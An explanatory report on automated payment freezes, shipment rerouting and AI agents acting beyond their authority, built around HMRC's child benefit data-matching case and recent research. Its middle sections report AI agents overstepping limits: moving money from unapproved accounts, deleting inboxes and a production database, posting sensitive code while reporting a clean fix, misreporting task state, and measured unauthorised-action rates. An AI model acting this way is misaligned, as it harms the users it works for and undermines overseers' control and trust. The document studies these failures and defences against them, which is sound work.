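# Risks of AI systems that freeze payments, reroute shipments or change prices without clear authority

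## What automated actions are, and what it means to authorise them

An automated action is a change to money, goods, prices or records that software makes without a person deciding the individual case. Banks use software to delay card payments that look fraudulent, shops use it to reorder stock and adjust prices, and freight companies use it to redirect cargo. Such an action can go wrong because it relies on false data, or because nobody with the right to decide approved it. Software can also repeat one mistake across thousands of cases before anyone notices.

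In spring 2025 Ellen and Kevin Edwards, from the English West Midlands, took their son to Cyprus for a week. Five months later HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, stopped their child benefit, a weekly state payment to people raising children, on the grounds that the boy had never come back. The BBC reported in *'HMRC stopped my child benefit after going on holiday'* that his passport had a Cypriot exit stamp and that the family had gone through the electronic gates on their return to Britain. HMRC has since restored the payments. It had used data matching, which compares two sets of records to find people or payments that look wrong. In this case it compared its benefit records with travel records held by the Home Office, the British interior ministry, to find claimants who had moved abroad.

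### From signal to reversal

The stop on the Edwards family's benefit followed the same steps as a bank's fraud check or a warehouse's automatic order.

1. A signal arrives, meaning some piece of data that seems to call for action. HMRC's signal was a flight out of the country with no matching flight back. The passenger records behind it show who intended to travel, so a cancelled holiday can look like a departure.
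2. A decision turns the signal into a proposed action. The Home Office returned the names of claimants who appeared to have been away for 12 weeks or more. Government guidance, in *Child Benefit if you leave the UK*, allows most absences of up to eight weeks, and up to 12 for a bereavement or medical treatment.
3. An authority check establishes whether the system may take this action, in this amount, against this person, at this time. Where nobody has built such a check, a working password takes its place.
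4. Execution changes the balance, the order, the price or the route.
5. Notice tells the affected person what has happened. HMRC sent its letter when it suspended the payment, so families lost the money before they could object.
6. Review puts the case before someone who can weigh new evidence. HMRC gave claimants a month to show that they lived in Britain.
7. Reversal undoes the action and, as far as possible, its effects. For eligible families HMRC resumed the payments and paid the arrears.

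The process comes from *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by Britain's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office. An early mistake does no harm if a later step catches it before the action is carried out. After that, the person affected has to catch it, and they may not know which record was wrong or whom to call.

### Access, permission, legal power and a person who answers

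Access is what a system can technically do with the credentials it holds. Authority is the right to take an action, granted by someone entitled to grant it. It requires both permission from the user or employer and a legal power over the money or goods in question. Accountability is separate from both and means that a named person has to answer for the result.

Suppose a company lets software pay invoices of up to £5,000 to suppliers on an approved list. An invoice for £4,800 arrives in the name of a known supplier but with a new bank account, and the software pays it. The software had access because the bank accepted its credentials. The company owned the money and could lawfully have approved the transfer, and its finance manager is responsible for the account. But the software lacked permission because nobody had approved the new account as a recipient.

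Suppose a freight company's software diverts a container to another port to avoid a queue. The carrier's booking system accepts the change, and the company has instructed the software to cut delays, so the software has both access and the company's permission. But the goods belong to a customer whose contract fixes the port of delivery, so the company has no right to change the port and cannot give that right to its software. If the company has also put nobody in charge of the software, the customer will struggle to find anyone who can explain the diversion, let alone reverse it.

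The gap in the child benefit case was different, because no one senior had weighed the decision. HMRC had a legal basis for using the travel data, and it said benefit law gave it discretion to suspend payments when eligibility was in doubt. But the National Audit Office reports that HMRC had appointed no single Senior Responsible Owner, the British civil service's term for the official who answers for a project. Staff at a workshop changed the process between the trial and the full launch, and HMRC explained that they had felt empowered to do so. An internal audit later found that they had made key decisions at too junior a level.

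These distinctions matter more when software decides for itself what to do. A customer who gives an AI system the password to a bank account has given it access and some form of permission, but whether the bank must treat every resulting payment as the customer's own depends on law and contract. *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (Gong, Samawi and Medda, 2026) starts from the principle that a model's conclusion in favour of a payment should never itself confer the right to make it. Ordinary access control checks whether a given identity may use the payment system, but an identity that passes can still propose the wrong amount or recipient. The paper proposes a separate program with fixed rules that compares each exact proposal with the permissions in force and, if they allow it, issues an approval that works once.

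Gong and colleagues tested the idea on 36 simulated violations, including excessive amounts, swapped recipients, expired permissions and missing approvals. A design that connected the agent directly to the payment system let all 36 through. A second design, with checks in the same software layer that ran the agent, let through 20, and the separate program let through none. The test used no live language model, and the researchers note that perfect scores are expected when a check is either compulsory or absent. The test therefore illustrates why the check must sit outside the agent, but it doesn't estimate how often real agents would exceed their authority. The researchers also acknowledge that software can confirm that somebody granted a permission, but people and institutions must still determine whether that person had the right to grant it and who answers for the consequences.

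### Rules, scores and agents

The oldest automated systems, including data matching, follow fixed rules. One such rule puts a case on a list if the claimant appears to have been abroad for 12 weeks. An official can read and approve a rule like this, and the approval covers every case the rule catches, but it does not extend to later changes to the rule. HMRC's data match searched the previous 12 months in its trial but the previous five years at its full launch. HMRC had not planned the change and discovered it only after the launch.

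In statistical scoring, a model trained on past cases scores each payment by how closely it resembles fraud, and the institution stops payments that score above a chosen threshold. The responsible manager approves the threshold and, in doing so, accepts some false positives, meaning legitimate people or payments that the system flags as suspect. A lower threshold catches more fraud but also stops more honest customers. The manager may be unable to say why a particular payment scored high, so the manager bases the approval on how the model performs over many cases.

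An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans steps and carries them out through tools such as payment or ordering interfaces. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which the agent plans how to make progress, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and starts again. The paper notes that rule-based systems can also run in cycles, but that agents built on language models are far more general. An agent asked to keep a warehouse stocked might compare suppliers, negotiate by email, place an order and pay a deposit without anyone having specified that sequence in advance.

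So nobody can approve an agent's actions the way an official approves a rule. The usual substitute is a mandate, a grant of authority that specifies which actions are allowed, up to what amount, for whom and until when. An organisation can add approval gates, points at which the system must wait for a person to approve the action. The number and placement of these gates largely determine how much the agent can do alone. Reid and colleagues list reasons for caution: language models invent answers, lose track of long tasks and react to small changes in the wording of an instruction. They also cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which found that people have fewer opportunities to intervene when an agent fails. A mandate that exists only as text in the agent's instructions is exposed to all of these model faults, because the limit holds only if the agent interprets the text correctly.

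Real systems combine the three. An agent with a valid mandate may act on a fraud score that draws on matched records, and the mandate does not correct a false record among them.

Much of the documented evidence of harm comes from rule-based systems, though public labels can obscure this. The OECD's *HMRC AI System Wrongly Cuts Child Benefits for Thousands* (2025) classed the child benefit case as an AI incident, although its entry on one press report said only that the analysis was "likely involving AI or algorithmic decision-making". The National Audit Office, which examined HMRC's own documents, describes a match between two sets of records. HMRC told the auditors that it had used no automated decision-making and that staff suspended each payment by hand. If so, software selected the families but people stopped the money, and the suspensions were not automated actions in the strict sense.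 The case is still good evidence about faulty signals, late notice and unclear responsibility, which would remain problems if an organisation put an AI agent in the same process, but it does not show how often an agent would exceed its mandate.

### The cost of acting and the cost of waiting

There is a serious case for letting software act without waiting for human review. A thief who has taken over a bank account can empty it in minutes, and a reviewer with a queue of cases cannot check every transfer before it leaves. Failing to stop a theft harms a customer just as wrongly blocking a card does.

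With public benefits, scale is a bigger difficulty than speed. HMRC pays child benefit to around 6.9 million families and estimated that fraud and error cost £270 million in 2024-25, or 2.0% of spending. Most of it occurs because claimants have not reported a change in their circumstances. HMRC may hear nothing from a family between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday, so a wrong payment can continue for years. Asking every family to confirm its eligibility periodically would burden millions of people who have done nothing wrong. In the trial, HMRC submitted 200,000 records for matching and opened 3,656 enquiries, less than 2% of the number of records. It judged 61% of the claimants it investigated ineligible.

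HMRC found overpayments even though the launch that followed was badly run. Its chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), told the House of Commons Treasury Committee that by late July HMRC had identified about 9,300 ineligible claimants and protected around £60 million. About 14,400 other claimants had been eligible all along.

Those two groups stand for two kinds of error that a system has to trade against each other. Let *p* be the probability that a suspect payment is fraudulent, *L* the loss if it goes through, and *C* the harm done by stopping it if it is legitimate. Stopping the payment has the lower expected cost when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or *p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*). If a fraud would cost £900 and a wrongful stop £100, it makes sense to stop the payment when the probability of fraud is above 10%. If the payment is somebody's rent and a wrongful stop also does £900 of harm, the probability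 should be above 50%.

*L* and *C* usually fall on different people, and the institution that sets the threshold tends to measure only one of them. A missed overpayment costs the taxpayer and appears in the accounts. A wrongful stop immediately affects one household, which then has to prove its innocence. Sharna Vincent, whose case appears in The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands without*, had to dispute a trip to Portugal that she had been too ill to take two years earlier. HMRC tracked the losses it prevented but did not directly measure claimants' experience. It had assessed the effect on eligible families beforehand as a "small additional administrational burden". By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people. The harm may have been greater than that figure suggests, because claimants were compensated only if they came forward and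 showed financial loss or distress.

The number of people a wrong setting harms is roughly the number of cases the process handles each day, times the share it gets wrong, times the days until someone stops it. HMRC opened 219 enquiries in the first week of its launch and 5,240 in the week beginning 20 October, by which time calls from claimants had already alerted it to a problem. Software that needs no staff to carry out each action can increase the number of cases it handles much faster.

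Some actions are also far harder to undo than others. Paying a missed benefit late replaces the money but does not reverse an eviction or cancel the interest on a loan taken out in the meantime. A diverted container can be sent back, at a cost. Money that a thief has moved through several accounts may be impossible to recover.

The form of a stop therefore matters as much as the decision to make one. A hold delays one payment or shipment and ends at a set time unless someone renews it. A freeze stops a person from using or receiving money until someone lifts it, so if the institution forgets the case, the person goes without. Where money could disappear within minutes, a short hold gives a human time to look. Suspending child benefit was never that urgent, since at the 2026-27 rate, waiting four weeks for an answer before suspending the benefit for one child would put £108.20 at risk. In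 March 2026 HMRC began giving claimants a month to respond before it stopped their money.

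## How an AI system comes to act beyond its authority

An AI agent can exceed its authority even when its data are correct and nobody is attacking it. This can happen when the agent uses a tool to take an action that would help with its task, and the software behind the tool accepts the request although nobody with the right to approve the action has done so. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, call this authorisation drift, which they define as an agent expanding the limits of its own authority while pursuing the user's goal, without outside instruction to do so. It can happen in at least five ways, and a single bad payment may involve several of them.

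### Credentials that allow more than the task needs

A shop owner wants an agent to check each morning which customers have paid. She gives it her online banking password because that is the quickest way to let it see the account. She has authorised the agent only to read, but the password lets it do anything she can do, including adding payees and sending transfers. If the agent later finds an unpaid invoice in her email and treats paying it as part of its bookkeeping, the bank will accept the payment.

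An agent that logs in with a customer's password has the customer's full permissions, no limits of its own and no separate audit trail, according to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*. The bank's log attributes the agent's payments to the customer, so she cannot use it to show that software sent the money.

Agents can also exceed their authority in office work. Cao and colleagues describe an agent that has to draft a follow-up email and already has the contact record it needs. It still queries the customer's private history and searches a manager's mailbox to add detail to the draft.

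A narrower credential prevents much of this, and a read-only connection would have been enough for the shop owner. But some legitimate tasks require the dangerous permission. An agent that handles refunds has to be able to issue them, and a credential that lets it do so will work whether or not the shop owes the refund.

### A goal that leaves the means open

An instruction such as "Get this camera before the sale ends" specifies a result but almost nothing about how to reach it. Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* describes a hypothetical case in which a user tells an agent to buy an item and gives it a credit card with no credit left. The agent finds money in a bank account, transfers some of it and completes the purchase. The user asked for the item but never said the agent could use that account, and the money might have been needed for next week's rent.

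Conventional business software avoids the problem because its designers fix in advance what each role may do. An agent receives much of its authority in ordinary language. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that such language is inherently ambiguous and dependent on context. Someone therefore has to decide whether the agent may take actions that the user's instructions don't mention. If it may do anything she has not forbidden, she has approved steps that she never imagined. But an agent limited to what she has spelled out has to ask about every click, so she gains little by delegating the task.

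Cao and colleagues take a middle position, counting an action as out of bounds if it breaks the rules of the environment or an unwritten professional norm. The boundary covers which data the agent may read, which tools it may use, how far the task extends and how long the agent may keep working. A single action outside any of these limits makes the whole run a case of drift.

Unwritten norms are difficult to apply because they vary. The owner of a small firm may be happy for an assistant to move money between her accounts, while a large company's finance department would treat the same transfer as a serious breach. Such a norm can limit an agent only if the agent can find out whose norm applies.

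### Authority that has ended

Suppose a manager allows an AI purchasing agent to order up to £10,000 of packaging from one supplier until the end of June. On 12 June the company falls out with the supplier, and the manager emails the purchasing team to stop all orders. The agent does not receive the email, and its instructions still contain the approval. Nobody has changed the ordering system, so the agent's login still works. On 13 June boxes run low, and the agent orders £6,000 worth. The order passes every check in the software because the manager withdrew the approval only by email.

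A better language model would not have helped, since nothing it could read contained the deciding fact. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, describe a class of such cases. The action is valid in form, the user has approved it and it suits the task, but it breaks the organisation's policy because of a fact the agent cannot see. Their test covers eight kinds of violation, balanced with safe cases, and they ran it on five models for a total of 600 runs. They reviewed every run by hand and changed 32 of the labels they had assigned to the cases in advance, about one in twenty. Someone therefore has to check what an agent did, because knowing the kind of case it faced is not quite enough to judge its conduct.

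Wu and Gong also built an enforcement program with access to the missing facts. It did substantially better than a filter that inspected only content, but they present this result as what is possible under favourable conditions. A real company would first have to record its withdrawals and exceptions where a program can read them.

Withdrawing an AI agent's authority has to include cutting off its access, because telling it to stop may achieve little if its password still works. National Law Review advises banks that let customers revoke an agent's access to make sure they can replace credentials and reset device registrations on request.

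An agent can also apply an approval to a case that the approval never covered. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) tests this with a queue of refund requests. One request exceeds the agent's approval limit but carries a named manager's approval, so paying it is correct. Another exceeds the limit and has no such approval. The task does not state the rule that separates them, and the paper reports that handling earlier cases correctly can lead an agent to commit a violation on a later one. In another version, the agent clears old files from a shared drive. The legal department has lifted its order to preserve one file, but a similar file must still be preserved.

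### Two agents and one commitment

A retailer's agent asks a supplier's agent to reserve 500 heaters for Friday. The retailer's agent records a cancellable reservation. The supplier's agent records a firm order, books a lorry and sends an invoice, which the retailer's payment software pays because the reference number matches. Each company's log looks correct on its own, but the retailer has bought 500 heaters when its managers approved only a reservation.

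*SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of payments that agents make to each other over blockchains, lists weak links between intent and payment among the main unsolved problems. In its model, a sound payment starts with a structured record that ties the money to the requested item, the terms and a reference number that stays the same through to the accounts. For the heaters, that record would also need to state whether the retailer could cancel. If the record's designers left that out, both agents could accept the same record and still act on different readings of it.

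Who can correct the mistake depends on who runs the agents. If one company runs both, a manager can correct them. Reid and colleagues distinguish this from agents of several organisations working under agreed rules, and from agents on the open internet, where no central authority exists. The retailer can change its own agent but not the supplier's, so the misunderstanding may be one that neither company can correct alone.

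An AI agent can exceed its authority using only tools it is permitted to use, so blocking forbidden tools doesn't completely solve the problem. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) examines agents competing on shared systems, where their permissions let them go beyond their assigned work. A program that checked authority as the agents ran blocked the violations and, when the task was winnable, prevented most of the harm to other agents. But an agent could still put another at a disadvantage by misreporting the state of its own task, because it was authorized to send messages. In a supply chain, an agent could similarly take stock from another customer by wrongly reporting an order as urgent.

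### Small steps that add up

Suppose an agent is allowed to spend up to £500 at a time on online advertising. A campaign goes well, and over one weekend the agent buys 40 packages at £450 each. No single payment breaks the limit, but the company has spent £18,000. A limit on each payment doesn't cap the total unless something also limits the number of payments.

An agent allowed to cut a price by up to 5% a day can reduce the price of a £100 jacket to £59.87 in ten days, because the cuts compound (100 × 0.95¹⁰ = 59.87). The manager who approved the 5% limit was probably thinking about one day's sales.

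An AI agent may split a large purchase into payments that each fall below an approval limit simply because a website sells licences singly. An employee who splits a purchase to stay below the limit usually knows what the limit is for, but the list of payments would look the same in both cases. The survey by Zhang, Xiang and colleagues distinguishes limits on single transactions from rules that depend on past transactions, such as a cap on cumulative spending. A mandate can contain such a cap, but enforcing it requires a running total across every account and every copy of the agent.

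### AI agents inside US bank accounts

In October 2026 American banks faced the problem of overly broad credentials on a large scale. The likely trigger, according to National Law Review, was Meta's launch of Muse, a personal AI assistant, several weeks earlier. Between 13 and 20 October JPMorgan Chase, Charles Schwab and Citigroup each publicly said they do not let outside agents log in with a customer's credentials. Wells Fargo rewrote its terms to put the risk on the customer. Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, said the firm blocked 10 to 20 attempts a week by unauthorised agents to move client money.

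On 22 October the news site Axios published *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), which reported that major US banks were detecting unauthorised agents inside customer accounts, and that some attempted actions that appeared independent of their users' instructions. Its sources were unnamed people familiar with the matter. In most of the cases they described, a customer had given an agent permission and login details, although most banks require people to log in to their own accounts themselves. In others, agents had contacted call centres or seemed to act on their own. One bank executive said it was hard to tell whether a customer had authorised an agent or it had "gone rogue" and gained access without permission.

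Little evidence supports the claim that agents acted on their own. Mills herself told CBS News, in *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, that the agents were not hacking or draining accounts. They were largely following their users' instructions, but without the bank's permission. CBS News's example of an action no user had approved was an agent that called a bank to complain before consulting the account holder. Morgan Stanley, one of the banks Axios named, said it had not observed rogue agents on its platforms, although Axios's sources said it had begun to block outside agents.

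Reuters' two sources confirmed only that banks were blocking AI agents, according to Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*. The claim that agents went beyond their instructions came from Axios, according to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*. Gulf News adds that there are no confirmed reports of customers losing money as a result.

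Much of the confusion comes from the word "unauthorised", which can mean without the customer's consent or without the bank's. A customer who gives an agent her password and tells it to pay the electricity bill has consented to the payment, but her bank has not consented to software logging in as her. David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, drew this distinction in his reply to Axios, saying that sharing a password may violate a bank's terms but is not a cyberattack. An industry source in Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026) went further, saying that a transaction cannot count as unauthorised if the customer shared the credentials.

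A customer who shares a password so that an agent can review her spending has not agreed to a transfer. An agent can also use a connection the bank has approved to send money that the customer never wanted to send. The bank's consent covers only the agent's access, so the agent still needs the customer's consent for what it does with her money. Some banks' new terms treat everything an agent does as the customer's own instruction, which makes her responsible for a payment but doesn't show that she wanted it.

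All of these cases can look alike to the bank. Speakers in American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* warned that banks built their fraud and identity defences for humans. An agent with a customer's own credentials can pass for the customer. The bank has a record of the login and the transfer but not of the customer's instructions to the agent, so the agent may have been following instructions when it seemed to act on its own, or exceeding them when its action looked routine. Schwab's weekly figure doesn't show which happened, because it counts attempts the firm blocked, whether or not the customer had asked for them.

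Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, has warned that agents could move household savings from accounts that pay about 0.1% to alternatives that pay 3.3% to 5%. National Law Review cites an estimate that this could cost banks $47 billion a year. An agent that moved the money on a customer's orders would be acting within the authority she gave it, but her bank would still lose the deposit. The security concern is real, because a password gives an agent the customer's full permissions. But showing that agents often act against their users' wishes would require evidence from someone other than the banks.

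### Damage inside companies

Agents have already destroyed data in other kinds of work. American Banker's *AI agents are going rogue. Here's what banks can do about it* describes a Meta executive who discovered that her agent, running on the open-source program OpenClaw, was deleting her email inbox. *the joy of liability* (2026), from the AI4FIs newsletter for financial institutions, describes an agent that deleted a production database, the live data a business runs on, in nine seconds and without human review. Tom's Hardware mentions an unsupervised agent that deleted a television programme's entire edit weeks before broadcast, forcing the programme off the air.

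These accounts are brief and second-hand. A deletion proves that an agent had the access to delete, but identifying the limit it crossed also requires knowing its instructions and the terms of its access. Still, the database case shows that supervision after the fact can be of little use. Nine seconds is hardly long enough for someone to read an alert, so a person could have prevented the loss only if the deletion had required their approval first.

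In a simulated test that Zhang, Li and colleagues based on a real case, a user asked an agent to find out why a program would not compile and allowed it to consult an online forum. The agent could also post through the user's account, though the user had not authorised it to do so. It published sensitive code in a forum reply and then reported the correct fix, so anyone who checked only whether the program worked would have recorded a success.

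Some overreach does no visible harm. Zhang, Li and colleagues imagine a woman who asks an agent to suggest emails she could archive or delete. The agent provides the list but also deletes a few promotional messages. She has lost nothing of value and may even be pleased. The researchers still count this as a failure, because she had kept the decision for herself and may have to answer for what the agent does in her name. A practical reason to agree with them is that the same behaviour could delete a contract from next week's emails, and she would again have no chance to object.

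### How often agents exceed their permissions in tests

Academic researchers have used simulated tasks to measure how often agents exceed their authority.

Zhang, Li and colleagues built 286 tasks in ten areas, including finance, travel and online shopping. They took 44 from documented cases and created the rest by varying the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent. Each task has an instruction, criteria for completing it and a list of actions that the user has not authorised. The agent could technically take those actions, but it could also finish the task without them. A simulated user answered questions, but only if the agent asked. The researchers tested four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three software set-ups, for a total of 6,864 runs.

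Agents took at least one unauthorised action in 19.2% of the runs. Across combinations of model, effort level and agent software, the rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's own software. More reasoning made almost no difference overall (19.3% at low effort, 19.1% at high). The agents were about as likely to exceed their authority when the action would cause direct harm as when it would not. Training a model to avoid harmful outcomes may therefore do little to keep it within its instructions.

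The violation rate was higher under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than under malicious ones (17.6%). Defences against attackers would miss many of the violations under ordinary pressures, because nobody had planted an instruction to detect. Agents that consulted the user before finishing had a lower violation rate than those that didn't (14.0% against 21.6%). This doesn't establish that asking prevented violations, since agents may have asked more often in tasks where they were less likely to go wrong anyway. Still, the association is consistent with the case of the maxed-out credit card, where asking the user one question would have been enough.

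Cao and colleagues found much higher rates of unauthorised action with a harsher test. Each of their 648 tasks offers a permitted but laborious way to finish and a tempting shortcut that the agent is not authorised to take. The most capable of the 13 models tested took an unauthorised step in 43% to 61% of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 92% of its runs and overstepped in 57%. Llama 4 Maverick overstepped in only 3% but completed just 27%, so its low rate is due more to failing at the tasks than to respecting the limits of its authority.

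Capable agents could often have finished their tasks without exceeding their authority. For 86% of the tasks analysed, at least one run succeeded with no violation. But a human check of 20 tasks found a feasible, permitted path in only 70% of them, which suggests that some tasks could not be finished without a violation.

The way tasks were selected also raised the rates. The researchers kept a task only if a shortcut was taken in at least two of eight trial runs. One of the two models used in those trials, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, later had the highest rate, perhaps partly because the tasks had been selected for leading it to take shortcuts. Most of the violations consisted of reading too much data, which is different from sending too much money.

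*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) tests eight models in five simulated economic scenarios, one of which includes a position limit, a cap on how much of an asset the agent may hold. In one version, GPT-5.4 broke the cap in 2% of the runs that counted, the smaller GPT-5.4-mini in 92% and the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in 94%. In a second version, which changed the intent behind the task, none of the eight models broke it. In a third, GPT-5.4-mini again kept to the cap, but Gemini 2.5 Flash broke it in 42% of runs, up from 6% in the first version. A company that tested its agent in only one of these versions could easily misjudge how reliably it keeps to the cap.

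In this test the larger GPT model kept to the limit far better than the smaller one, but in the test by Cao and colleagues the more capable models overstepped more. This may be because a strong model follows a numerical cap well but also finds more shortcuts where limits are unwritten. The two papers also treat inaction differently. Suppose an agent acts in 10 of 100 runs and breaks a rule in five. Counting every run gives a violation rate of 5%, but the financial test excludes runs without any action, so its rate would be 50%. The lower figure is closer to what the owner of an idle agent would experience, while the higher one better indicates the risk once the agent starts to trade.

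A bank or shop cannot use any of these percentages to predict how often its own agent will misbehave. Cao and colleagues say their stress test does not estimate how common drift is in ordinary use. If *q* is the share of real tasks that offer a tempting unauthorised action, and *r* is the share of those in which the agent takes it, the overall rate is *qr*. With *r* at 50% and *q* at 1%, an agent that handles 10,000 refunds a day would exceed its authority in 50 of them. The tests measure *r* under conditions that their designers chose, but *q* depends on a company's customers, systems and instructions, so a simulation cannot measure it.

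Simulations can also miss violations. Cao and colleagues counted a violation only when an agent's action matched an entry on a list they had prepared in advance, so they would have missed any kind of overreach they had not foreseen. A real company usually has no such list. It may learn of an unauthorised refund or order only when a supplier complains or the accounts fail to balance, and by then the agent may have repeated the action many times.

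## How a fraud flag becomes a stopped payment

Software can stop the wrong person's payment without exceeding its authority. Even if a bank has approved the fraud model, the score that triggers a freeze and the freeze itself, the system can still block an honest customer's card. The number of these false positives depends on the quality of the signal, how rare fraud is, and what the bank checks between the flag and the freeze.

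### From a score to a freeze

A bank uses a second set of rules to turn a fraud score into an action. If scores run from 0 to 1,000, the bank might let a payment through below 600. Between 600 and 850, it might text the customer to ask whether she made the payment, and above 850 it might freeze her account. Data matching often shows only whether a name is on a list, so a weak match leads to the same action as a strong one unless staff check the cases first.

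Depending on the action a bank links to a fraud score, doubt about one payment can block all of a customer's money. A suspicious £40 card purchase is a reason to delay that payment, but if the score triggers a freeze of the whole account, the customer also loses access to her wages and this week's rent. The harm is greatest when the account holds someone's only income, as with the unemployment-benefit cards that Bank of America's fraud filter froze during the Covid-19 pandemic.

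A freeze also shifts the burden of justification from the bank to the customer, who must now give a reason for the payment to go through. If she is ill or never opens the bank's letter, the payment stays frozen. The bank may even record the case as confirmed fraud because nobody disputed it.

### Most flags can be wrong even in an accurate system

Let π be the share of payments that are fraudulent. The detection rate *s* is the share of fraudulent payments that the system flags, and the false-positive rate *f* is the share of legitimate payments that it flags by mistake. Among all payments, a share π*s* is fraudulent and flagged, and a share (1 − π)*f* is legitimate and flagged. Precision, the share of flagged payments that really are fraudulent, is therefore

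precision = π*s* / (π*s* + (1 − π)*f*).

Suppose a bank handles 1,000,000 payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its system catches 90% of the frauds and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate payments. It therefore flags 900 fraudulent payments and 9,990 legitimate ones. Only about 8% of the flagged payments are fraudulent (the system's precision), even though the system classifies about 99% of all payments correctly.

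Catching every fraud would raise precision only to 9%, because false flags would still outnumber true ones ten to one. Cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% instead would raise precision to 47%. Precision would rise by about the same amount if fraud were ten times as common and the system were unchanged. A supplier that tested the same system on a sample in which half the payments were fraudulent would measure a precision of 99%, so a precision figure means little without the fraud rate in the sample.

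A second check before the freeze can raise precision to a level that a better model often cannot reach. Suppose the bank puts all 10,890 flagged payments through a check that clears 95% of the legitimate ones and keeps 90% of the frauds. About 810 frauds and 500 legitimate payments remain, so precision rises to 62%. This works only if the second check uses different evidence. If the first flag came from a wrong address in a database, looking up the same address again will confirm the mistake.

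Precision is easier to measure than the detection rate because a bank can investigate every payment it flags. It learns about missed frauds only when customers report them, and some may go unreported.

### When a freeze does more good than harm

Whether 8% is good enough depends on what the bank does with the flag. Under the rule for weighing the two kinds of error, freezing a payment is worthwhile only if *p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*), where *p* is the probability of fraud, *L* is the loss that freezing a fraudulent payment prevents, and *C* is the harm that freezing a legitimate one causes.

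If freezing a fraudulent payment prevents a £500 loss and freezing a legitimate one does £100 of harm, a freeze is justified only when the chance of fraud is above 100/600, or about 17%. Only 8% of the bank's flags are correct. Freezing on all 10,890 flags would prevent £450,000 of fraud but do £999,000 of harm to honest customers. To break even, the bank would have to reduce its false-positive rate from 1% to about 0.45%.

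It could also choose a milder action. If a two-hour hold does £5 of harm and gives a reviewer time to catch the fraud, the threshold falls to 5/505, or about 1%, and the same flag easily justifies the hold. The hold prevents fraud only if someone reviews the payment before it ends.

The rule is harder to apply than it looks, for two reasons. First, it concerns each case, while precision is an average over all flagged cases. A group of flags that is 40% right overall may contain a subgroup that is only 10% right, and freezing that subgroup can do harm even though the average is above the bank's threshold. Second, *L* is the loss that the freeze prevents compared with the next best action, which is rarely to do nothing. If a text message to the customer would have stopped the same fraud, the freeze has prevented very little extra loss. Both points matter in the British child benefit case.

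### What HMRC's trial measured

HMRC followed up the cases its data match flagged, so the National Audit Office could publish real counts for the figures the bank example had to assume. In the trial, from March to December 2024, HMRC sent the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 claimants and got back 4,262 matches. It dropped 79 after simple checks, such as whether the claimant had died or was already under enquiry.

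Experienced compliance staff then looked up the rest in the records of Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which British employers deduct income tax from wages. If someone had kept earning a wage in Britain while they were abroad according to the travel data, HMRC left the claim alone. This check cleared 527 people, who kept their money and never received a letter. HMRC suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 as soon as it opened an enquiry, and eventually ruled 2,245 of them ineligible.

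The 61% success rate that HMRC reported is for the match and the payroll check together. The match alone was right in 2,245 of 4,183 cases, or 54%, when the 527 people whom the payroll check cleared are included. By comparison, about 50% of HMRC's other child benefit compliance enquiries found fraud or error, as did about 40% of its earlier enquiries into tax credits, a benefit that has since closed.

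The trial also shows how much precision depends on the fraud rate. The match wrongly flagged 1,938 of roughly 198,000 eligible people, a false-positive rate of just under 1%. The imaginary bank's rate was almost the same, but precision in the trial was 54% instead of 8%, mainly because wrong payments were far more common. At least 2,245 of the 200,000 claimants were ineligible, more than one in a hundred, compared with one fraudulent payment in a thousand at the bank. The detection rate is unknown because HMRC did not investigate the claimants the match did not flag.

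HMRC took the high share of ineligible claims as support for suspending payments at once. But giving a month's warning would have risked only about £108 for one child. Since 61% of enquiries were right, immediate suspension is better than a month's warning only if it harms the average eligible family by less than about £169 (108 × 0.61/0.39). For a family that depends on the money, a missed bill and a few days spent collecting documents could easily do more harm than that.

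### Three changes before the full launch

At a workshop in May 2025, operations staff, analysts and policy staff redesigned the process, moving the payroll check from the start of an enquiry to its end. In *Child Benefit*, Treasury minister Tomlinson (2026) told Parliament that HMRC had made the change at an operational level to streamline the process, and that employment would come up later in any enquiry. The National Audit Office gives staffing as the reason. HMRC had planned to use former tax credits staff who knew compliance work, but their transfer was late, so it used temporary staff. HMRC thought the payroll check was too complicated for newcomers because reading the records takes judgement, since a payment may be a pension or come from a foreign employer.

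Because HMRC suspended payments at the start of the enquiry, moving the payroll check to the end meant that a person with a steady job in Britain would lose the money before HMRC looked at the payroll record. The change looks harmless on a flow chart because every case still goes through the check.

The workshop also replaced the form for people who had travelled to the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Some people who move there keep their right to child benefit under Britain's withdrawal agreement with the EU, and the trial had shown that HMRC needed more information about them. The new letter had 14 pages and more than 70 questions, compared with 14 questions on the trial's form. HMRC sent it to everyone who had travelled to those countries, including British families who had been on a week's holiday. It had not tested the letter or consulted its own customer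 service specialists. HMRC cannot say how many people received the letter but believes they were the majority.

The third change, which was unplanned, extended the search from 12 months of travel to five years. HMRC did not notice at first because the share of records that produced a match stayed about the same. The longer period created many more chances for a return record to be missing, and made it more likely that the match would flag people for absences before their child was born.

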